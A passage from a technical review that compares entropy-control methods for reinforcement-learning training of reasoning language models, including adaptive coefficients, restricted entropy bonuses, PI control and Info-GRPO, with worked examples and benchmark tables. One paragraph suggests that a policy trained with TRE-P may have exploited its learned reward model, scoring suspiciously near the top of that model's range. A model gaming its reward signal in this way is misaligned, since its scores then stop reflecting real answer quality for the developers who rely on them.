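| 1 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.19 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

A single step below the target sets the coefficient to 0.005, a value that eventually broke Skywork-OR1-Math-7B when held constant. A second step raises it to 0.010, the largest value in the same test. The rule has no upper limit, so 20 consecutive steps below the target would raise the coefficient to 0.1. The controller's safety therefore depends on the switch-off at step 3, which removes the bonus as soon as measured entropy passes the target.

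Switching off the bonus stops it from raising entropy further but doesn't bring entropy back down. From step 3 to step 7, only the task reward can lower it. If the bonus had already made the model so erratic that it got every answer wrong, all the advantages would be zero and the task reward would have no effect. The run would then be stuck at high entropy even with the bonus off.

The last two steps in the table show a different problem. The stored coefficient always equals 0.005 times the difference between the number of steps entropy has spent below the target and the number it has spent above. If entropy spends 100 steps above the target, the stored coefficient falls by 0.5. The coefficient is applied only when entropy is below the target, so if it is negative, it penalises entropy when entropy is already too low.

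He and colleagues probably did not train with a negative coefficient, and their software more likely stopped it at zero. Their loss formula requires a coefficient of zero or more, and they report that Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's entropy generally stayed above the target of 0.2. Under the printed rule, such a run would have built up a negative coefficient, and any dip below the target would then have triggered a penalty that pushed entropy down further. The training code is public, so developers can check it for a floor, and anyone working from the equation alone should add one.

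### How the controller performed

The best evidence for the controller is the training of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 throughout training, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose steadily. Training used two updates per batch, as did the test of constant coefficients, in which four of the five runs ended in an entropy explosion. He and colleagues did not set up these runs as a matched comparison, but the results favour the controller.

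He and colleagues also tested the controller under harder conditions, in Ablation 9. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with four updates per batch, a setup in which entropy had collapsed quickly and test scores had suffered when there was no entropy bonus. With the controller, entropy did not collapse and scores were higher. But entropy remained unstable even as the coefficient adapted, and they advise against using the controller with many updates per batch. They found entropy acceptably stable with one or two.

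Ablation 9 compares using the controller with using no entropy bonus. It therefore supports the claim that some entropy control helps when a batch is reused several times, but it can't show that an adaptive coefficient is better than a well-chosen constant one.

He and colleagues, who developed the controller, suspect that the instability arises because the bonus covers the entire vocabulary, which "may increase the probability of many unintended tokens". This is the tail explanation again, but they did not test it by restricting the bonus to part of the vocabulary.

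Measurement timing could also explain the instability. The controller measures entropy once per batch, so the same coefficient presumably applies to all four updates. If the first update raises entropy past the target, the other three keep raising it. If entropy fell faster between measurements, the stored coefficient would also climb higher before the switch-off. Developers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring entropy again before each update while leaving the bonus on the full vocabulary.

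The controller also depends on He and colleagues' filter, which removes groups with identical rewards. Suppose 60% of groups have identical rewards and all groups have the same number of tokens. Without the filter, the task signal would come from 40% of the tokens and the entropy bonus from all of them, so a coefficient of 0.005 would have the same relative weight as 0.0125 with the filter. The share of groups with identical rewards changes as the model learns, so the effective strength of the bonus would change even if the coefficient stayed the same.

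### Smaller adjustments within fixed limits

Shen's method, AEnt, changes the coefficient more gently. It has a band of acceptable entropies instead of a single target, and it leaves the coefficient alone while entropy is inside the band. In the notation used here, the rule is

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \beta\,\max(H_{\text{low}} - \tilde H_k,\,0) - \beta\,\max(\tilde H_k - H_{\text{high}},\,0),$$

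after which the software moves the result to the nearest value within a fixed range. $\tilde H_k$ is entropy measured without the least probable part of the vocabulary, which AEnt's bonus also ignores, and $\beta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Shen chose different settings for the two main experiments:

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy band (nats) | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
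| Starting coefficient | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Speed of adjustment, $\beta$ | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Permitted coefficients | 0.0006 to 0.009 | 0.00004 to 0.001 |
| Adjustment begins | Third pass through the data | Second pass through the data |

Under the first group of settings, AEnt's coefficient rises by 0.0001 in one step if entropy is 0.05 nats below the band. At that gap, it would need 70 steps to go from its starting value to its maximum. Skywork-OR1's rule would add 0.005 in one step, 50 times as much, and it would add the same amount if the gap were smaller.

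AEnt adjusts the coefficient more when the error is larger. If entropy jumped to 1 nat, the coefficient would fall from 0.002 to its minimum of 0.0006 in a single step. Because that minimum is above zero, AEnt keeps pushing entropy up slightly even when it is far too high, and relies on the task reward to bring it back down. Skywork-OR1's rule would turn the bonus off completely in this case.

Shen compared the controller with a constant coefficient in the experiment with the modified bonus. The adaptive coefficient prevented the explosion in entropy and length that occurred with the constant one, and the two had similar test scores.

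This is the controller experiment most relevant to response length, because both runs used the same type of bonus and Shen measured length as well as entropy. It supports the view that adjusting the coefficient can prevent a length blow-up. However, a smaller constant coefficient might have worked just as well. The bonus in both runs also left out part of the vocabulary, so the result might not hold for a bonus over the full vocabulary.

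In the main experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AEnt's entropy stayed stable after step 175, when entropy under a standard bonus began to fluctuate. AEnt differed from the standard bonus in both the coefficient rule and the tokens covered, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The controller prevented an explosion in length, but the bonus still had some effect. Shen notes that AEnt's responses were moderately longer than those from plain GRPO or the standard bonus.

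### Giving hard problems a larger bonus

A controller with a single coefficient treats every problem the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that hard problems need more exploration than easy ones, and their method, AER (Adaptive Entropy Regularization), gives each problem its own coefficient. For problem $q$, it is

$$\lambda_k(q) = \alpha_k\,\frac{\max(0,\ \rho - g(q))}{\rho},$$

where $g(q)$ is the share of sampled responses that are correct and $\rho$ is a threshold, normally 0.2. If none of 16 responses is correct, the problem gets the full coefficient $\alpha_k$. With one correct response, it gets 69% of it, and with four or more it gets no bonus.

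A second part of the method sets the target entropy to a fraction, normally 40%, of the model's entropy at the first training step. Zhang and colleagues measured the initial entropy of two models on easy and hard problems. It ranged from 0.93 to 1.44 nats at a sampling temperature of 1, and from 0.07 to 0.12 nats at 0.6. (Unlike SAC's temperature, this one affects only how the software draws tokens.) A fixed target of 0.2 nats would be far below the initial entropy at a temperature of 1 and above it at 0.6.

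The overall scale $\alpha_k$ then follows a rule similar to Skywork-OR1's:

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k + 0.005\,\mathrm{sgn}(H^\star - e_k)\big).$$

Here $H^\star$ is the target, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ is +1 when entropy is below it and −1 when entropy is above it. This rule has the floor at zero that the printed Skywork-OR1 rule lacks, but it does not turn the bonus off as soon as entropy passes the target. If 20 steps below the target raise the scale to 0.1, the scale takes 20 steps above the target to return to zero, and the bonus keeps pushing entropy up during those steps.

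The AER controller kept the entropy of Qwen3-8B-Base near its target for about 600 steps, while entropy under plain GRPO dropped sharply in the first 100. The average response was shorter than in the comparison run, even though entropy was higher. So a controller can raise entropy without lengthening responses, at least when entropy is as low as it was in this experiment, a few hundredths of a nat.

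This result also weakens He and colleagues' guess about the vocabulary. AER applies its bonus over the full vocabulary and, judging by the listed batch sizes, makes four updates per batch, the number at which Skywork-OR1's controller was unstable. A full-vocabulary bonus with four updates per batch therefore doesn't always fail, although AER's lower target and its focus on hard problems may have protected it.

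The two approaches conflict more sharply over groups with no correct answers. He and colleagues remove these groups, whereas AER gives them the largest bonus. Zhang and colleagues also tried a threshold of zero, so that only groups with no correct answers received a bonus. The model's average score over four benchmarks was 55.8%, slightly higher than the 55.4% with the usual threshold. A difference this small could be chance, but giving the whole bonus to groups without a task signal clearly did not ruin the model. The controller may explain why, since it reduces the overall scale of the bonus whenever these groups push entropy above the target.

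It is less clear how much of AER's success comes from the adaptive part. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different parts of the method and reported accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Their scores average as follows:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 46.0% |
| Tuned constant coefficient | 48.8% |
| Larger bonus for hard problems only | 53.7% |
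| Adaptive scale and target only | 53.5% |
| Full AER | 55.4% |

Focusing the bonus on hard problems improved the average as much as the adaptive scale and target did. The description of that run implies that its overall scale was constant. If so, much of the trouble with a standard bonus comes from which problems it applies to, not only from its fixed coefficient.

The two parts may not be fully separate, however. The adaptive-only run has the same four scores as a run of the full method with a threshold of 1. At that threshold, the coefficient is $\alpha_k(1-g(q))$, which still gives harder problems a larger bonus. If the two are the same run, Zhang and colleagues did not test an adaptive coefficient on its own.

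All of these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks. They can't rule out damage later in training, so the case for AER's stability depends on its entropy curve.

### Controlling entropy without a bonus

Skywork-OR1's controller and its closest successors can strengthen or weaken an upward push on entropy, but they cannot push it down. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the entropy bonus with a control that can raise or lower entropy by changing how much training learns from good and bad responses.

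The method relies on their result that, when rewards are binary, training only on responses with positive advantages lowers entropy, while training only on those with negative advantages raises it. Jin and colleagues likewise traced entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and controlled entropy by changing the weight of those tokens. In EntroPIC, the correction at step $k$ is

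$$u_k = K_p\,(e_k - H^\star) + K_i\sum_{j<k}(e_j - H^\star).$$

Training multiplies positive advantages by $1+u_k$ and negative ones by $1-u_k$. When entropy is too low, $u_k$ is negative, so the model learns less from successes and more from failures.

This is proportional-integral control, a standard method in engineering. The proportional term responds to the current error, and the integral term to the sum of past errors. For example, with invented gains of $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.1$, a target of 0.2, and an entropy that has stayed at 0.15 for ten steps, each term contributes −0.05. The correction is therefore −0.10, and training multiplies positive advantages by 0.90 and negative ones by 1.10. When entropy returns to 0.2, the proportional term becomes zero but the integral term remains at about −0.05, which can offset a steady tendency for entropy to fall.

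Skywork-OR1's stored coefficient is also a running sum, but each update depends only on whether entropy was above or below the target, so a miss of 0.001 nats has the same effect as a miss of 0.1. The controller has no proportional term, and its only immediate response is the switch-off.

Yang and colleagues prove that entropy converges to the target under their method. The proportional term is enough when each batch of fresh responses is used for only one update. With several updates per batch, the proportional term alone leaves a permanent error, and the integral term is needed to remove it.

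The result for fresh responses relies on the idealised assumption that ordinary training leaves entropy unchanged at the target, because a proportional term alone applies no correction there. He and colleagues found that entropy still declined gradually with one update per batch, so in practice the integral term is probably useful whether training makes one update per batch or several. The proof for several updates also uses a loss without the clipping that GRPO normally applies.

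The final version of EntroPIC changes the weights only for tokens with a probability above 95%. Yang and colleagues chose this group after an experiment in which they left out different kinds of tokens and found that the high-probability ones had the larger effect on entropy. They report stable entropy with both fresh and reused responses, in training on more than a million prompts. The project page also plots runs with several target entropies. This evidence of stability is more varied than that for the other controllers, though it comes from the method's developers and mostly from mathematical reasoning tasks.

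EntroPIC has no effect on groups in which every advantage is zero, because there is nothing to reweight. So, unlike an unfiltered bonus, it can't keep flattening the distribution on problems where the task reward provides no signal. But it also can't lower entropy if nearly every group has only wrong answers.

The printed formula also does not limit the correction. With the invented gains above, an entropy of 1.7 nats would give a correction of at least 1.5, provided past errors had not been negative. Training would then multiply negative advantages by −0.5, which would lower entropy by making the confident tokens in wrong answers more likely. Small gains or a limit on the correction would prevent this.

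### Changing direction during training

Using a fixed target means assuming that the same level of entropy is right throughout training. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, instead proposes raising or lowering entropy based on what it calls entropy discrepancy, roughly the difference in the model's uncertainty between problems it tends to solve and those it tends to get wrong. The entropy coefficient becomes positive when this difference is large, which encourages variety, and negative when it is small, which encourages confidence.

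The negative coefficient is deliberate here, unlike the one that Skywork-OR1's printed rule can produce, and it lets the schedule lower entropy directly. The paper reports that the schedule improved pass@K over ordinary reinforcement learning by 6.7% on AIME 2024 and by 17.52% on puzzles. Pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts is correct, so it rewards variety. These gains suggest that the schedule helps exploration, but they are not evidence that it prevents an entropy explosion, since pass@K can be high even when most attempts are bad.

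Other methods change the entropy target during training. Wang, Tissue and colleagues, in *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, compare entropy to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce over a run. They argue that steady entropy keeps training stable, while a rapid fall speeds up improvement in the short term, so one run can use both. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) follows a planned entropy curve by filtering responses before each update. The remaining responses determine whether the update raises or lowers entropy, so this method needs no bonus either.

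If it is best to lower the entropy target during training, a controller that holds entropy at 0.2 until the end may keep the model more uncertain than necessary. Under a full-vocabulary bonus, some of that extra uncertainty may come from giving more probability to tokens that don't fit the context.

### What an average entropy target misses

The main objection to adaptive control is that an average entropy target does not specify which tokens the entropy comes from. A model can reach 0.2 nats by dividing its probability among sensible words or by spreading 1.15% of it across the vocabulary tail. A controller that measures only the average treats both cases the same way.

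Holding average entropy steady could even encourage the model to leak probability onto stray tokens. Suppose that a tenth of positions start with 2 nats of entropy each and the rest have none, for an average of 0.2. The model then learns to reason better, and the uncertain positions fall to 1 nat each. This lowers the average to 0.1, so the controller turns on the bonus. If sensible alternatives don't supply the missing entropy, a leak of about 0.55% per token, spread evenly over the vocabulary, would bring the average back to roughly 0.2. The entropy curve would look healthy, but about 249 in 250 responses of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one stray token.

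This is an invented worst case. In a healthy model, a bonus acts mostly on tokens that are already plausible, and the task reward discourages stray tokens that lead to wrong answers. A controller avoids the problem to the extent that these two effects keep the tail small for the whole run, and an entropy curve can't show whether they do.

Predictable text can also cause a controller to strengthen the bonus unnecessarily. If a 1,000-token response averages 0.25 nats of entropy per token, and the model starts adding 500 tokens of repeated checks that average 0.01, the overall average falls to 0.17. The model is as uncertain in its reasoning as before, but Skywork-OR1's controller would respond to the lower average by adding a bonus at every position. In this case, longer responses would cause the stronger bonus, whereas the usual explanation is that a stronger bonus causes longer responses.

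Shen's controller partly answers the objection by excluding the least probable tokens from both the bonus and the measurement, so a leak into those tokens doesn't count toward the entropy band. But with Shen's settings, about 100,000 tokens of a Qwen-sized vocabulary still count, and a leak into them would be just as hard to detect.

Replacing the bonus does not remove the problem either. When EntroPIC gives more weight to confident tokens in wrong answers, it lowers their probability and raises that of the rest of the vocabulary. Likely alternatives gain the most in absolute terms, but tail tokens gain by a similar percentage. The controller then measures the result with the same average.

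With a constant coefficient, growing leakage of probability into the vocabulary tail eventually raises entropy, which gives developers a useful warning. A controller can also hide that warning. When it works as intended, entropy stays flat because the controller weakens the bonus or the task reward removes uncertainty elsewhere. Developers who use one would need to track the tail's total probability separately.

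## The view that the bonus should be restricted or left out

An adaptive controller changes the weight of an entropy bonus but not the tokens it covers. Some other remedies compute entropy over plausible tokens only, so that spreading probability across the vocabulary tail adds little or nothing to the bonus. Others drop the plain bonus and slow the fall of entropy by changing how the model learns from its responses.

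### Computing entropy over fewer tokens

AEnt, the method by Shen whose coefficient rule appears above, uses what it calls clamped entropy. At each position, the software ranks the vocabulary by probability and discards the lowest-ranked share. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then takes the entropy of the result. If $K_t$ is the set of tokens it keeps,

$$\tilde H_t = -\sum_{a \in K_t} \tilde\pi(a \mid s_t)\,\log \tilde\pi(a \mid s_t), \qquad \tilde\pi(a \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\sum_{b \in K_t}\pi(b \mid s_t)} .$$

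In the two main experiments, AEnt discards 33% and 25% of the tokens, respectively. Shen reasons that the model has already learned from a lot of text, so the tokens it ranks lowest are unlikely to be the best ones.

*TRE* keeps far fewer tokens and has two variants. TRE-K keeps a fixed number, normally the two most probable. TRE-P keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. If one token alone reaches 99%, the set has a single member and the bonus at that position is zero. The loss for one position is

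$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\frac{\log |V|}{\log |K_t|}\;\tilde H_t ,$$

which training multiplies by 0.001 and adds to the task loss. The minus sign makes this a bonus, since training minimises the loss. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the sign out, so anyone who copied it literally would be penalising entropy.) The fraction is a scaling factor. The entropy of $|K_t|$ tokens cannot exceed $\log |K_t|$, so the scaling gives every set the same maximum as the full vocabulary.

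Take an invented vocabulary of six tokens, in which "so" has a probability of 0.60, "but" 0.30 and "then" 0.094, while three nonsensical tokens have 0.002 each:

| Measure | Tokens kept | Entropy (nats) | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | All six | 0.93 | Not scaled |
| AEnt, discarding a third | The three words and one nonsensical token | 0.90 | Not scaled |
| TRE-P, 99% | The three words | 0.89 | 1.45 |
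| TRE-K, two tokens | "So" and "but" | 0.64 | 1.65 |

The differences between the measures matter more in a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. In the earlier examples, a 95-to-5 split between two words and a 1.15% leak spread over the whole vocabulary both had a full entropy of 0.20 nats. Before scaling, all four measures give 0.20 for the split. For the leak, clamped entropy is 0.13, the TRE-P value is 0.03 and the TRE-K value is almost zero.

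AEnt therefore still rewards this leak about two-thirds as much as a plain bonus does. TRE-P rewards it slightly, because the most likely token has less than 99% of the probability and the software has to add nearly 20,000 tail tokens to reach that threshold. TRE-P's protection weakens wherever more than 1% of the probability has leaked, though long responses would already have serious problems by then.

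In a healthy model, the third of the vocabulary that AEnt discards has almost no probability. If each of those tokens has a probability of one in a billion, together they add about 0.001 nats to the entropy. The clamp then hardly changes the bonus, so AEnt's stability probably comes more from its adjustable coefficient. The clamp did help in Shen's synthetic task, even where the plain bonus gave no gain, but the agent in that task started close to the uniform distribution, where discarding actions removes substantial probability.

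### A strong push that stays among the top tokens

TRE's scaling factor is about 17 for two tokens, so when two tokens hold nearly all the probability, a coefficient of 0.001 pushes them towards an even split as strongly as a plain bonus with a coefficient of 0.017.

In the paper's tests on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, with a limit of 512 tokens, a plain bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy to almost zero. TRE-K pushed harder towards uncertainty, but only among the two most likely tokens, and the same model scored 66.28%, about two points more than without a bonus. This is good evidence for the tail explanation, because a strong push did not harm accuracy when it was confined to the top candidates.

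*TRE* tracks the average probability of the most likely token, which reached about 0.99 on Countdown without a bonus. Under TRE-K it dropped to about 0.67 in the middle of training, while under TRE-P it fluctuated early on and then settled at around 0.9. The drop under TRE-K probably occurred because TRE-K always rewards a second candidate, even at positions where only one token is right, such as the digit after "2 + 2 =", whereas the TRE-P bonus switches off at those positions.

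*TRE* also tested larger sets. Raising the number of tokens from 2 to 10 lowered the Countdown score from 66.28% to 65.04%, and raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% lowered it from 66.96% to 65.7%. *TRE* attributes both drops to unlikely tokens entering the set. However, the first change also cuts the scaling factor from 17 to about 5, so it weakened the bonus as well as widening it. Runs with a constant scaling factor would separate the two effects.

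A narrower bonus can still lower accuracy. *TRE* tested one that depends only on the probability of the most likely token and rewards the model for lowering it. Countdown accuracy fell to 60.78%, more than three points below the score without a bonus. The paper attributes the drop to the model no longer being able to commit to its best choice. Leakage is another possible explanation, because this bonus takes probability away from the most likely token without favouring sensible alternatives over the rest of the vocabulary.

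### What restriction leaves open

Even a bonus restricted to two tokens can make the tail somewhat more likely, because softmax divides each token's weight, the exponential of its logit, by the total weight of all tokens. Suppose the bonus turns a 95-to-5 split between the two tokens into an even one. It lowers the favourite's logit by as much as it raises the other's, so the favourite's weight falls by much more than the other's rises, and their combined weight drops to 44% of what it was. The tail's weight has not changed, so its share of the total grows by a factor of 2.3.

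This growth stops once the two words are equally likely, whereas a full-vocabulary bonus keeps flattening the distribution until all tokens are equally likely. The calculation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately and that the task reward does not counteract the bonus. Even so, it shows that the tail's total probability can change under a restricted bonus, so developers using one would still need to measure it.

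Restricting the bonus also doesn't protect the end token. After a complete answer, the end token and "Wait" may well be the two most likely tokens, so both are in the restricted set. If the end token has a probability of 0.95, TRE-K pushes it towards 0.5, and does so 17 times as strongly as a plain bonus with the same coefficient. In the earlier example, where each missed chance to stop adds 200 tokens, a drop from 0.95 to 0.5 would raise the average overrun from 11 tokens to 200, though the extra text might be coherent.

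AEnt and TRE both use the loss form, so neither rewards an early token for entropy that comes later. Summing restricted entropy into the reward would bring back the incentive for length, because restricted entropy is never negative either. Suppose each token averages 0.2 nats, divided between two sensible words. With a coefficient of 0.001, a plain summed bonus for 5,000 extra tokens would equal the reward for a correct answer. With TRE-K's scaling, about 290 tokens would be enough. The padding would be less random than under a full-vocabulary bonus, because a long series of even choices between two top candidates would earn the largest bonus.

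### Fresh responses instead of a bonus

If the bonus causes these problems, developers could leave it out and prevent entropy collapse another way. The simplest alternative is on-policy training, in which the model is trained on each batch once and then generates new responses.

He and colleagues saw entropy collapse rapidly with two or four updates per batch, both when they divided the batch into smaller pieces and when they used the whole batch repeatedly. Smaller pieces give noisier updates, so they tested whether the noise or the reuse caused the collapse. They trained on batches of 32 and 16 problems, the same sizes as the pieces, but generated new responses for every update. Entropy did not collapse prematurely, and with enough training these runs overtook the ones with stale responses. A larger batch did not help when they still made four updates from it, and entropy may even have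 fallen faster.

Their baseline run had one update per batch, a limit of about 16,000 tokens and no entropy bonus. After 2,700 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, trained with fresh responses and the adaptive controller, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6% on the same benchmarks. The released model also went through several training stages, so the comparison is not controlled, but it makes it hard to argue that a strong reasoning model needs an entropy bonus.

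On-policy training, which uses only fresh responses from the current model, takes less extra time than one might expect. A thousand steps took He and colleagues 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 with four, because writing the responses took about 90 hours in both cases. However, the extra updates sped up learning at first. On-policy training is also impossible in some systems, such as asynchronous ones, where the model keeps changing while other machines are still writing responses with an older copy.

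Leaving out the bonus removes both mechanisms discussed above, which are the direct reward for extra tokens and the bonus's effect on tokens that the model never sampled. It does not guarantee short or coherent text, because a model can fall into a repetitive loop while its entropy is low.

### A wider upper clipping limit

Clip-higher, a technique from DAPO, is a remedy for runs that make several updates per batch. In successful responses, GRPO normally stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the response. This holds back unlikely tokens, since one that started at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. Tokens that started above 83% are unaffected, because a 20% increase would take them past 100%. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%, which lets the token that started at 1% reach 1.28%.

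Clip-higher gives a token's probability more room to rise only if the model sampled that token in a response with a positive advantage. Unlike an entropy bonus, it therefore doesn't directly raise the probability of tail tokens that appear in no successful answer. It also has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because the probabilities have not yet changed at that point.

He and colleagues tested it with four updates per batch. Limits of 25% and 26.5% slowed the fall of entropy and improved test scores. At 28%, the value DAPO recommends, entropy rose sharply and scores did not improve. So entropy can grow uncontrollably even when the objective doesn't reward it, and the gap between helpful and harmful settings can be as narrow as it is for an entropy coefficient. They reported entropy and accuracy but not response length, so the results don't show whether the text became longer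 or less coherent.

### Limits on the tokens that drive entropy down

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both by Cui and colleagues, restrain only tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage. When a likely token has a positive advantage, the update makes it even more likely and lowers entropy. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, while KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes moving away from the previous policy at those positions.

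Neither method rewards entropy, so neither rewards long or random text. But KL-Cov might make stray tokens harder to unlearn. A single token's covariance is the difference between its log-probability and the average, multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the average. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.2 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 99%, in a correct response with an advantage of 1.73, has a covariance of 0.33. A stray token with a probability of one in a million, in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, has a covariance of 7.9. KL-Cov would therefore restrain the update that should make the stray token rarer.

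This failure is this report's own calculation rather than an observation, and it could be checked by counting which tokens the penalty selects. In the settings Hu and colleagues list, Clip-Cov acts only on covariances between 1 and 5, so it would not change this token's update.

### Variety between responses

Hu and colleagues designed Info-GRPO to produce different solutions without making each token uncertain. For each problem, the model writes eight responses to the original prompt and eight to a version with a short added phrase about choosing a random seed, a number from 1 to 10. The number has no meaning in itself, but training encourages the model to associate each number with a particular way of solving the problem, so that changing the number changes the approach.

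The objective adds the following term to GRPO:

$$\lambda\,\big(0.5\,H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{seeded}}\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005 .$$

This rewards entropy on the original prompts and penalizes it twice as heavily on the seeded ones. If both weights were 1, the expression would correspond to mutual information, which measures how much the response depends on the seed. At test time, the model receives only the original prompt.

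Info-GRPO keeps a small full-vocabulary bonus and offsets it with a larger penalty. The ratio between the two seems to matter more than their overall size. With equal weights, training became unstable and the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.50% on AIME 2024, below the 57.92% for plain GRPO. With the penalty weighted twice as heavily as the bonus, the model scored 62.08%, and it still scored 57.08% when Hu and colleagues multiplied both terms by 100.

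Entropy fell faster than under plain GRPO and training rewards were higher, which is evidence against an entropy explosion in these runs. The penalty should also discourage padding if the two terms are summed and credited to earlier tokens, because a longer seeded response would usually lose more than a longer original one would gain.

It is less clear that the seeds cause the improvement. Adding seed phrases to ordinary GRPO lowered the five-benchmark average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 45.04% to 42.23%, so the phrases did not help by themselves. But Hu and colleagues did not test the entropy terms with one fixed seed, which they acknowledge is needed to isolate the effect of varying the seed. Greater variety also did not always improve accuracy. On AIME 2025, Info-GRPO gave Qwen2.5-7B the most varied responses of the six methods they compared, but its accuracy was 8.75%, compared with 10.83%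 for GRPO and 12.08% for Clip-Cov.

### How the remedies compare

Shen and *TRE* each compare a restricted bonus with a fixed one and with no bonus. The AEnt rows below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and all figures are percentages:

| Test | No bonus | Fixed bonus | KL-Cov | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | Not tested | 46.8 (AEnt) |
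| Mathematics, distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | Not tested | 64.4 (AEnt) |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 (TRE-P) |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 64.1 | 63.2 | 66.5 | 67.0 (TRE-P) |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.5 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 (TRE-P) |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 75.3 (TRE-P) |

The restricted bonus comes first in every row, but mostly by a small margin. AEnt beats the fixed bonus by less than two points, and its adjustable coefficient may account for some of that gain. AEnt also matched GRPO's best score on the smaller dataset sooner, in 35 GPU-hours compared with 49 for the fixed bonus.

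TRE-P and KL-Cov are nearly tied on MATH at the smaller model size. TRE-P's clearest win on a task with verifiable answers is Countdown at 7 billion parameters, where responses could not exceed 512 tokens. The MATH runs allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but *TRE* does not report how long the responses were.

The paper's largest gain is on a third task, where a learned reward model scores answers to general requests. TRE-P raised the smaller model's average from 3.24 to 3.88, while KL-Cov reached 3.39. But that reward model's scores ranged only from −3.5 to 4.0 and averaged about zero on its training data. The 3.88 average is suspiciously close to the top, so the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model. *TRE* places that question outside its scope. This was also the only task where a reader could have judged whole answers for coherence and padding, so the lack of length figures or independent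 ratings is a real gap.

Hu and colleagues cover more of the rival remedies. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.22 | 45.04 | 62.45 |
| DAPO, including clip-higher | 38.72 | 46.79 | 63.30 |
| Clip-Cov | 39.34 | Not tested | Not tested |
| KL-Cov | 39.32 | Not tested | Not tested |
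| Skywork-OR1's controller | 40.43 | 47.95 | 63.48 |
| Info-GRPO | 41.42 | 49.05 | 65.99 |

The results in the Skywork-OR1 row come from models that Hu and colleagues trained with the controller, using a target entropy of 0.2, not from the released Skywork models. The controller does worse than GRPO on the first model and better on the other two. Its gain of 2.91 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC, a benchmark of 83 problems, where it scored 81.02% and GRPO scored 66.57%. Both average 39.7% over the other four benchmarks.

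Info-GRPO has the highest average on all three models, although its lead over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.2 points. On a fourth model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled model based on Llama, it averaged 61.62%, compared with 58.73% for GRPO. The consistency across models is the best argument for Info-GRPO, since Hu and colleagues trained each model once per method and half a dozen correct answers can noticeably change an AIME score.

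The results for KL-Cov depend heavily on the set-up. It was the strongest competing method in *TRE* but did worse than GRPO in tests by Hu and colleagues, and the set-ups differed so much that the two papers came close to testing different methods. *TRE* applied the penalty to 20% of tokens, while Hu and colleagues applied it to 0.2%. Following the published configuration, Hu and colleagues also gave KL-Cov half the learning rate of Info-GRPO and half as many responses per problem.

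In all three papers, each team ran the comparisons for its own new method and tried more settings for that method than for its rivals. *TRE* reports three set sizes and three probability thresholds for its own method but uses a single coefficient for the plain bonus in the main comparison. Hu and colleagues varied both weights in Info-GRPO, the number of seeds and the token limit, and checked those choices on benchmarks that also appear in their results. These advantages could account for a gap of one or two points.

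None of the three comparisons measures how well a remedy prevents long or incoherent output. Only Shen plots response length, and none of the papers counts truncated or incoherent responses. The longest token limit in each paper was between 7,168 and 8,192, about half the limit in the Skywork-OR1 test, where none of the five fixed coefficients kept entropy steady.

### What would decide between them

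A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs, and developers would choose settings on problems that they don't use for the final scores. The plain bonus would need tuning too, because a remedy that beats one arbitrary coefficient may not beat the best one. The comparison would also include the simplest option, one update per batch and no bonus, since any entropy bonus should do better than that.

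They would then apply the chosen settings, unchanged, to several datasets. The same coefficient can have opposite effects on two sets of mathematics problems, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that the settings will work on another. A method that needs new settings for each dataset has the same problem as a fixed coefficient.

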